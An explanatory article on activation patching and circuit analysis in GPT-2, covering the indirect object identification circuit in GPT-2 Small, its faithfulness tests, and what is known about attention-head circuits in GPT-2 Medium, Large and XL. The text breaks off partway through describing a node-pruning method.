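# Using top-ranked activation-patching heads as stand-ins for circuits in GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL

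## Attention heads, circuits and activation patching

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Each model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which internal computations produce such scores. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, researchers have traced a few simple tasks to individual attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between token positions. Such accounts are rare or partial for the three larger models. A study that needs one may therefore interfere with each head in turn and treat the k heads whose disturbance changes the output most as the circuit for the task. How well this shortcut works depends on the type of interference and the meaning of "circuit", and researchers use both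 terms loosely.

### The GPT-2 family and its heads

The four models share one design and differ in size. Lin and Schuler (2025) list the dimensions below in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*. The total number of heads in each model is calculated by multiplying its layers by its heads per layer.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Width | Parameters |
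|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 | about 124 million |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 | about 355 million |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 20 | 720 | 1,280 | about 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 1,600 | about 1.6 billion |

*MARS-M* (2025), a paper on training methods, gives the same layers, heads and widths, but lists XL at 1.5 billion parameters. Width is the length of the model's vector for each token position. Width divided by the number of heads per layer is 64 in all four models, so each head has an internal channel of 64 numbers. XL has more than eight times as many heads as Small, spread over four times as many layers.

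*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every layer then adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately. The layers have no other channel between them, and the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier components have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

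To "read" from the stream means to multiply it by a matrix, and to "write" means to add a result back in. An attention head does both, and its output at position i is

h(x)_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the stream at position j. The matrix W_V determines what the head reads there, the weights A_ij determine how much each position contributes, and W_O determines how the result is written back into the stream at position i. The weights sum to 1 and make up the head's attention pattern; a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. Where a head moves information from is therefore separable from what information it moves.

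Elhage and colleagues show that a layer's attention output is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs, so it is meaningful to change one head while leaving the others in that layer unchanged. However, changing a head can also change heads in later layers. For example, a head in layer 9 can compute its attention pattern from the output of a head in layer 7. By convention, "9.6" means layer 9, head 6, with both counts starting at 0.

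### Indirect object identification

The task that recurs throughout this literature comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They call it indirect object identification, or IOI. A sentence introduces two people, mentions one of them again as the giver of something, and stops just before the name of the receiver. One such prompt, with a corrupted partner, is:

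- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (right answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (right answer: John)

The corrupted prompt replaces the second mention of the giver with the other name, a corruption that Zhang and Nanda (2023) use in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The original and corrupted prompts have the same length, differ in a single token and have opposite answers.

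Wang and colleagues measure performance mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the sentence calling for a name. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit, a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The correct name's average probability was still only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

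Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components such as heads as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They take the circuit's output to be the logits the model produces when every node outside the subgraph is knocked out. Calling a set of heads a circuit is therefore a testable claim that these heads can do the task when the others contribute nothing specific to it. Their circuit for GPT-2 Small has 26 heads. They leave the MLPs running throughout, so the claim covers only the attention half of the model.

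### Activation patching in three runs

A search for the heads in a circuit usually begins with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its value from a run on another prompt. Zhang and Nanda describe the procedure as three runs. For one head and the pair of prompts above, they go like this:

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds the model the clean prompt and stores the head's output.
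2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds it the corrupted prompt and records the logit difference, still counted as Mary minus John.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds it the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the output of that one head with the stored clean value.

If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", the head carries information that matters for telling the two prompts apart. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) specifies that the code replaces the existing value with the stored one just before the multiplication by W_O and runs all other heads, positions and MLPs unmodified. Later components still compute from a residual stream that contains the patched output, so their own outputs may change. A single-head effect therefore includes the rest of the network's response to the patch.

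Raw changes in logits are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers normalise them:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that the patched head alone fully restored the clean behaviour. In an invented example, the clean run gives 4.0, the corrupted run −4.0, and the patched run −3.6. The effect is (−3.6 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0) = 0.4 / 8.0 = 0.05, so the head closes 5% of the gap. If the patched run had given −4.4, the effect would have been −0.05, and the head's clean output would have been pushing away from the right answer. Some heads do have negative effects, so a ranking needs a rule for handling them.

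A single-head effect of 0.05 is not negligible in this setting. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) exchanged the heads of GPT-2 Small at the last token position, and none of the 144 heads had an effect above 0.073 on its own. The best pair reached 0.466, more than three times the 0.146 that two heads at 0.073 would give if effects simply added up. So a head's individual effect does not measure how much it contributes, and the contribution of a set of heads cannot be inferred from their individual effects.

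Repeating step 3 for every head gives each head a score, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. Zhang and Nanda patch a head at all token positions at once and average over 500 prompts. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so the same sweep would take 1,200 × 500 = 600,000 patched runs. That is a lot of computation for a model of this size, but still a routine amount. Most of the method's appeal is that it avoids the slow manual work of inspecting what each head does.

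### Noising, ablation and path patching

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean values into a corrupted run to find which heads are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run to find which heads the model needs to keep the behaviour. The same formula works for noising, except that a harmless patch scores 1 and the damage is 1 minus the score.

Noising and denoising the same head can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with two toy circuits. In the first, a later component needs the outputs of two heads together. Denoising one head achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. In the second, either head is enough by itself. Noising one head has no visible effect because the other is still intact, while denoising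 either one restores the answer. A researcher who only denoises would therefore miss both heads in the first circuit, and one who only noises would miss both in the second.

Denoising also tends to favour later components. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the pair into "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution, so restoring it recovers "Prize" without the head.

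The two patching directions differ less with the Mary and John prompts. Both prompts are valid IOI sentences, so swapping which one counts as clean gives much the same experiment with the names exchanged. The directions differ more when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names and has no right answer.

Ablation does not need a partner prompt. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero to measure what the model loses when the head adds nothing. But later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for patching another kind of model, warns that zero ablation necessarily puts a network outside its normal range of activations. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, to measure what the model loses when the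 head supplies only what those prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical template but three unrelated names, which removes information about which name is repeated but preserves where names belong. However, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out, no actual input produces this average.

Activation patching takes its replacement activation from a real prompt. It measures how much of the difference between two prompts passes through a head, which is narrower than what either kind of ablation measures, and it doesn't detect anything the prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people but misses components that register only that the answer is a country. Similarly, patching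 between the Mary and John prompts can find heads that carry information about which name is repeated, but not a head that only marks that the next word should be a name. Whether such a head belongs to "the IOI circuit" depends on how one defines the task.

All of these interventions let a change spread to everything downstream. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route, to test whether one component affects another directly or through something in between. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique and first applied it to the route from each head to the logits, where the change could pass along the residual stream and through MLPs but not through any other attention head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that only path patching can distinguish. In one, head A affects the output through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts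 or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching of A and B can give the same results in both cases.

A list of important heads does not identify which paths through those heads carry the signal, and the number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of layers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalises the method to any set of paths through a network. In its running example, which has two layers, the input can bypass both layers, pass through either one alone, or pass through both in turn, giving four paths.

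### True, reference and proxy circuits

Much of the confusion over the larger GPT-2 models comes from using the word "circuit" for three different things. The first is the true circuit, the set of components and connections that actually carry out a task in a given model. Researchers do not observe it directly, but infer everything they claim about it from interventions like those above.

A reference circuit is a published account that names the heads, assigns them roles, traces the connections between them and tests the whole circuit by intervention. The standard example is Wang and colleagues' account of IOI in GPT-2 Small, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* counts among the few built using both knockouts of groups of heads and rankings of individual heads. A reference circuit can still be incomplete, and Wang and colleagues report that their own checks left gaps.

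A proxy circuit is the set of k heads with the largest single-head patching effects, where the researcher chooses k. Studies use one when no reference circuit exists. It doesn't specify what role each head plays or how the heads connect. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which patches components one at a time to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which patches many components at once to check that a proposed circuit covers everything the task needs. A proxy circuit comes from exploratory patching, so treating it as the circuit assumes, without a confirmatory test, that it covers everything the task needs.

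*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) lists ten heads for IOI in GPT-2 XL, beginning with 41.9, 36.17 and 42.7. The list is not quite a proxy circuit in the sense above, because the heads are ranked by path patching to the logits and the paper also examines what some of them do. Taken alone, though, the list has the same limits. It identifies which of the 1,200 heads act most directly on the answer, so it could omit a head that affects the answer by influencing one of those ten from several layers earlier.

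## What a full circuit account contains: the case of GPT-2 Small

The reference circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small sets the standard for judging a proxy circuit in a larger model. To describe where each head acts, Wang and colleagues label five token positions. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

- IO is the indirect object, "Mary".
- S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, "John".
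- S1+1 is the token just after S1, here "went".
- END is the last token, "to", where the model predicts the next word.

### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

The search starts at the logits and moves towards the input. At each stage Wang and colleagues choose a receiver, such as the logits or an input of heads they have already found. They then use path patching to measure how much every other head affects the answer directly through that receiver. One measurement takes four runs:

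1. The code runs the original sentence and stores every activation.
2. It does the same for a sentence with three unrelated names.
3. It runs the original sentence again and holds every head at its stored value, except the head under test, which gets its value from the three-name sentence. The MLPs recompute, and the code saves what the receiver would have computed.
4. It runs the original sentence a last time, inserts the saved value at the receiver and lets everything downstream respond.

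The effect of that route is the change in logit difference between the ordinary run and the fourth run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

With the logits as receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at END lowered it, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three put an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, applied each head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only there, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They call these three heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to,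 so the paper calls them negative name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

The next receiver was the name movers' queries. A head sets its attention pattern by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to that point, so a change to the query at END can redirect a name mover. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a strong effect by this route. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to IO. These four heads are called S-inhibition heads because they normally suppress attention to the subject.

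Wang and colleagues also worked out roughly what these four heads write. They patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, which let them change two signals separately: which name occurs twice (the token signal) and where that name first stood (the position signal). A simple sum fits the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Inverting only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Inverting both signals lowered it to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The heads mostly pass on information about position in the sentence and rely less on the name itself.

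S-inhibition heads attend to S2, so other heads must already have put the position of S1 there. Using path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, Wang and colleagues found two kinds of head that do this. Duplicate token heads attend from S2 back to S1. Induction heads attend from S2 to S1+1, which they can find because previous token heads have copied information about S1 into the residual stream at S1+1. As a check outside the task, Wang and colleagues ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens. Most of these heads behaved as their names suggest, but head 0.10 did not behave like a duplicate token head. They label it "fuzzy", along with 5.8 and 5.9, two induction heads with diffuse attention.

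Wang and colleagues found the last group by knocking out all three name movers at once. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They kept eight of these as backup name movers, using a 2% cut-off for direct effect after the knockout, and they describe the choice as arbitrary. Since the backups contribute little while the name movers are intact, patching one head at a time tends to miss them.

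| Role | Heads | Acts at | Mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | varies between IO, S1 and S2 |

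In the example sentence, the duplicate token and induction heads detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before, and where. At "to", the S-inhibition heads pick up that information and pass it into the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend more to "Mary" than to either "John", and copy "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues summarise the procedure in three steps: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

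### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then set three criteria for judging whether these 26 heads are the right ones. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when mean ablation knocks out every head outside C. The backslash means "without", so C \ K is the circuit with the heads in K also knocked out.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, which is why the circuit is often said to recover 87% of the model's performance.

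**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same components are knocked out of both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small. For example, a model might have two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to give the answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete, because the model can still give the answer when that mechanism is knocked out of both and the circuit can't.

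The 26 heads have too many subsets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues searched in three ways. Random subsets gave small gaps, as did knocking out one whole role at a time. A greedy search, which built K by adding heads one at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence. One of the damaging sets was 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which mixes name movers, induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets. Something outside the 26 heads evidently compensates for such losses, but the researchers did not identify it.

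**Minimality** requires each head v to have a large effect on the circuit's score when some set K of other heads in the circuit is also removed, meaning that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. For head 5.5, K is the other three induction heads. The circuit scores 2.12 without those three and 0.97 when 5.5 is removed as well. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but some barely reached that. For backup head 9.0, the best reported case is a fall from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is also lenient, since the researcher can search for the K that makes a head seem most useful.

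Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues assembled a "naïve" circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads or the fuzzy ones, which leaves 13 heads by count. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, no worse than that of the full 26-head circuit. Only the completeness tests separated the two. Random and role-by-role knockouts quickly showed that the naïve circuit was incomplete, though both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. Negative heads help explain how a less complete circuit can score well. Removing the two negative heads from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above that of the full model.

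### Harder tests of the same circuit

The 87% also depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-evaluated the circuit under small variations of the original procedure. Replacing mean values with activations from individual three-name sentences lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the specified ones. Ablating connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised it. The median score was well above 100% for the version that Miller and colleagues think best represents the original hypothesis, which specifies both connections and positions. Scores also varied between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The 87% is therefore an average over sentences under one type of ablation, and the score on any given sentence can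 be far from it.

Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's original authors, later tried a stricter check called causal scrubbing. It keeps the original input only along the paths that the explanation says matter, and feeds every other path input from a sentence with different names. If the explanation covers everything important, the model should still give the same answer. The fairest comparison with the original claim allows MLPs on all the circuit's paths. In that version, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. A tighter version preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, and left several of the circuit's inputs unrestricted. It kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

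The fall from 87% is partly due to differences between the tests. Replacing activations with those from another sentence does more damage than replacing them with averages. Causal scrubbing also selects individual paths, whereas the original check selected whole heads, so a name mover could still receive a correct signal by a route the explanation doesn't mention. Variengien concluded that the explanation was weaker than the faithfulness score had led him to think, but not weak enough to cast serious doubt on the main claims. He still considered the circuit one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but many other paths matter and nobody has a short description of them.

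In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar questions into three statistical tests. They tested whether the circuit and the full model each outscore the other about half the time, whether the model's score with the circuit removed is unrelated to the full model's score, and whether each connection in the circuit matters more than one added at random. The IOI circuit failed all three, and about 20% of its connections could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the original minimality result, which concerned heads rather than connections and allowed other heads to be missing. The circuit did pass a more forgiving test. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the entire model, so it is clearly not an arbitrary selection.

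### When the circuit beats the model

If the model follows the three-step procedure, it should perform worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day." The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of the subject instead did not hurt performance, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

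That experiment used the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit by itself on two variants. DoubleIO inserts "Mary was happy." before the final clause, and TripleIO adds "Mary sat on a bench." as well. The figures are logit differences, apart from the ratio:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Original circuit ÷ model | Extended circuit |
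|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

The circuit did much better than the full model on prompts that its supposed algorithm cannot solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockout procedure and named the effect "S2 hacking". The circuit description includes a route into the duplicate token heads from S2 only, because S2 is the only repeated name in standard IOI prompts. Running the circuit alone therefore ablates the route from the second "Mary", which removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. This steers the S-inhibition heads towards suppressing "John", which happens to be correct. Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated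 circuit.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits the model uses on these prompts and found that they needed no new heads. To restore the routes from the extra mentions of "Mary", they added 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the original 110. The extended circuits produced a little under 80% of the model's logit difference in both cases. The list of 26 heads therefore held up on sentences that were not used to find it. But the list alone is not enough to predict how a circuit will perform. The original and extended circuits contain exactly the same heads, yet on TripleIO the original has a logit difference of 3.174 and the extended circuit 0.974.

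Overshooting also occurs outside this circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same three criteria to a different task and finds a set of 189 heads. When these heads run alone on one type of label, they reach a margin of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model.

### The missing MLPs

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running when they tested the 26 heads, but removed MLPs in separate experiments. Removing any single MLP except the first usually had little effect. Removing every MLP after the first brought the logit difference to −1.1, so the task depends on the later MLPs collectively, though their role remains unexplained.

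In another well-studied circuit, MLPs perform the main computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to raise the scores of later years. The total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones was 81.7% for the full model and 72.7% when only the circuit's paths received the real starting year, so the circuit recovered 89.5% of the performance. When the circuit received a false year and everything else the real one, the measure fell to −36.6%. Hanna and colleagues also found the circuit active where it gives wrong answers, as in "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year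 17", with YY standing for two digits. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the circuit's connections without losing faithfulness. Even a perfect ranking of attention heads would find only the components that carry the year and omit the MLPs that do the comparison.

### What "reference" can mean

Researchers often treat the 26 heads as the correct answer when testing circuit-finding algorithms. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six such algorithms on GPT-2 Small partly by comparing their top-scoring heads with the published set. Miller and colleagues warn that these comparisons can mislead when the reference circuit and the algorithm rest on different kinds of ablation. Their evidence comes from tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits are not in dispute. In one of them, a connection carries only position information, which is the same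 for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not when activations are swapped in from another input, which leaves it intact. Three algorithms had seemed to recover the true circuit only imperfectly, but all three recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was based on the same kind of ablation they used.

A reference circuit is therefore better read as a set of claims with uneven support, made under stated conditions. For IOI those conditions are 15 sentence templates, attention heads only, and averages over three-name sentences. Under these conditions, the evidence for the name movers is strong, since path patching, attention patterns and copying tests all agree. Path patching and the signal experiments also give good support for the S-inhibition heads. The evidence for the fuzzy heads is weaker, and the backup heads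 were selected using an arbitrary cut-off. A method that misses the name mover 9.9 on this task has probably gone wrong, but one that misses the backup head 9.0 may not have. A method that returns a head outside the 26 may even have found part of what the greedy completeness search showed to be missing. The roles may not carry over to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads acting directly on the logits do not attend to the two names.

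## Which circuits are known in GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL

Researchers have published sets of heads for GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. The usual reason for using a proxy circuit in these models is that circuit definitions exist only for GPT-2 Small, but this is close to true only for reference circuits. For Medium, researchers have worked out the roles of heads on two tasks and given shorter accounts of two more. For Large and XL, they have published results on several tasks, mostly without identifying the heads' roles.

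### Indirect object identification in Medium

In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads acted directly on the logits, as in Small. Not all of these heads attended to the two names, so the researchers suspected more complex behaviour than that of Small's name movers, but they did not investigate further.

Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick went further in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They applied the same backward search to Medium, which gave the correct name the higher logit in all 1,000 of their IOI sentences. Their search had three stages, with the logits, the movers' queries and the inhibition heads' values as receivers. They report that every component of the circuit in Small is also active in Medium. The heads they name include:

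- **Induction:** 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9.
- **Inhibition:** 12.3, 13.4 and a third head, which the main text gives as 13.13 and an appendix gives as 13.14.
- **Mover:** 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15.
- **Negative mover:** 19.1.

Anyone copying this list into code should check the third inhibition head first.

In Small, the two negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, whereas Medium's negative mover, head 19.1, attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of the wrong name. This helps the model, and 19.1 has the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head. It depends on a mostly separate set of earlier heads (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9), not on the inhibition heads that influence where the name movers attend. A study that carried the label over from Small would therefore get the sign of 19.1's effect wrong. Since 19.1 attends to only one of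 the two names, it may be part of what Wang and colleagues noticed, but they did not say which heads they meant.

Merullo and colleagues name no previous token or backup heads in Medium. They also report no test of faithfulness, completeness or minimality, so their work doesn't show how well the listed heads would do the task with all the others knocked out.

### A second task and a repair

The paper mainly tested whether a second task uses the same heads. In this task, Colored Objects, the model sees one solved example and then a question of the same kind. The question might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small does poorly on this task, so the researchers used Medium instead. Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with about 33%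 for guessing.

The circuit resembles the one for IOI, with one stage replaced. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. Heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, then attend from the last token to the question and pass on which object it is about. They replace IOI's inhibition heads, and direct the movers towards a colour instead of away from a name. To test this role, Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the relevant words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Blocking three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

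To compare the two circuits, Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two tasks together gave 32 different heads, 25 of which (78%) appeared in both sets. Of the other seven, four are only in the IOI set (three inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three are only in the Colored Objects set (the content gatherers), so the sets have 29 and 28 heads respectively. The researchers chose 2% because it was the smallest cut-off that included the heads they considered part of both circuits, and they warn that there is no agreed way to measure overlap. Even this account therefore relies on a ranking with a cut-off. Unlike a proxy circuit, it repeats the ranking at every stage, so a head that acts only through later heads can be included.

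The inhibition heads were not idle on Colored Objects. They spread their attention over all the colours in the question and the answer to the solved example, and patching them slightly improved the logit difference. Merullo and colleagues therefore set the attention of the three inhibition heads and 19.1 by hand, putting half on each of the two wrong colours:

| Heads with attention set by hand | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
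|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes, but the rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was bound to help.

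The movers give better evidence because the intervention didn't set their attention directly. After the intervention, they attended less to the wrong colours, by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Heads with a larger direct effect on the logits beforehand also tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.69). The IOI account predicts these changes when the inhibition heads receive a useful signal. The experiment supports the link from inhibition heads to movers on a task that wasn't used to find it, but it doesn't test the rest of the circuit.

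An appendix describes circuits for two more tasks in Medium more briefly, each from about 200 examples. For greater-than, the circuit has nine heads and nine MLPs. Early heads pass the starting year along, and MLPs 17 to 23 do most of the comparison, much as the late MLPs do in Small. Only three of these 18 components are also in the IOI circuit. For naming capital cities, early and middle MLPs build up information at the country's position, and seven heads then move the capital to the end of the sentence. Four of those seven are also movers on IOI and Colored Objects. In both circuits, at least half the listed components are MLPs, which a ranking of heads would leave out.

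### Lists of heads in Large

Merullo and colleagues also patched the path from every head in Large to the logits, and they list the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. Five heads appear on both lists (21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17), and all five are movers. The search stopped at this stage, so it could not find any inhibition or induction heads that feed them.

*APP* (accelerated path patching; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of heads. It covers GPT-2 Small and Large and two models from another family, but not Medium or XL. Its baseline automates the full path-patching search, starting at the logits, keeping every head whose effect is far enough above the average, and then treating those heads as the next receivers. The faster version first discards heads that two scores both rate as unimportant. Both scores take little compute. One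 uses a head's weights and activations, and the other uses the difference between its activations on clean and corrupted prompts. Path patching then searches only the remaining heads.

The table gives the number of heads in each circuit. The percentage is the share of the model's logit difference that remains when every other head takes its value from a corrupted prompt.

| Task | Small, full search | Large, full search | Large, faster search |
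|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 (97.0%) | 193 (92.6%) | 92 (68.3%) |
| Greater-than | 8 (79.7%) | 27 (75.7%) | 23 (76.9%) |
| Gendered pronouns | 5 (74.7%) | 73 (73.9%) | 23 (79.7%) |
| Induction | 22 (93.4%) | 67 (90.9%) | 87 (84.1%) |
| Docstring | 36 (60.0%) | 95 (68.0%) | 50 (54.4%) |

The gendered pronouns task is to continue "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" with "she". The induction task is to complete a name that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

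Large has five times as many heads as Small, but its IOI circuit here has nine times as many. This doesn't show that Large needs all 193, because Andersen and colleagues tried only a few thresholds and kept the smallest circuit that reached 75%, where one did. On gendered pronouns, the faster search found 23 heads, all among the 73 from the full search, and these 23 performed better than the 73. The full search had evidently kept many heads that the task doesn't need. Andersen and colleagues measured the faithfulness of each set of heads but didn't try to work out what each head does.

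Andersen and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had applied path patching to the larger models they tested. They overlook the 2023 appendix, although Merullo and colleagues had patched only to the logits. Andersen and colleagues also say that the translation of circuits from Small to larger models remains to be studied, which is fair for Large.

### Two views of XL that do not match

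For XL, Merullo and colleagues again list ten heads per task, and the lists for IOI and Colored Objects have no head in common. When they checked what the ten IOI heads do on both tasks, they found that four are movers on both (35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4) and 39.9 is a negative mover on both. The other five, including 41.9 and 42.7, have no label. Top-ten lists can therefore make two tasks appear to use unrelated heads even though several heads play the same role in both. The researchers attribute the lack of overlap to a larger model having more routes to the same result, which makes the same heads less likely to rank highest on both tasks.

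Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, took a different approach. Their method learns a mask m between 0 and 1 for every component, from whole attention layers and MLPs down to single numbers inside them. During training, each component outputs a mixture of its activations on a clean and a corrupted prompt:

output = m · clean + (1 − m) · corrupted

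Training rewards the masked model for matching the original model's predictions and for preferring the right answer, and penalises it for each mask that stays on. At the end, the code rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Switching off a whole layer's attention also switches off every head in it. A "pruned" head still passes on anything that the clean and corrupted prompts share, as in ordinary activation patching.

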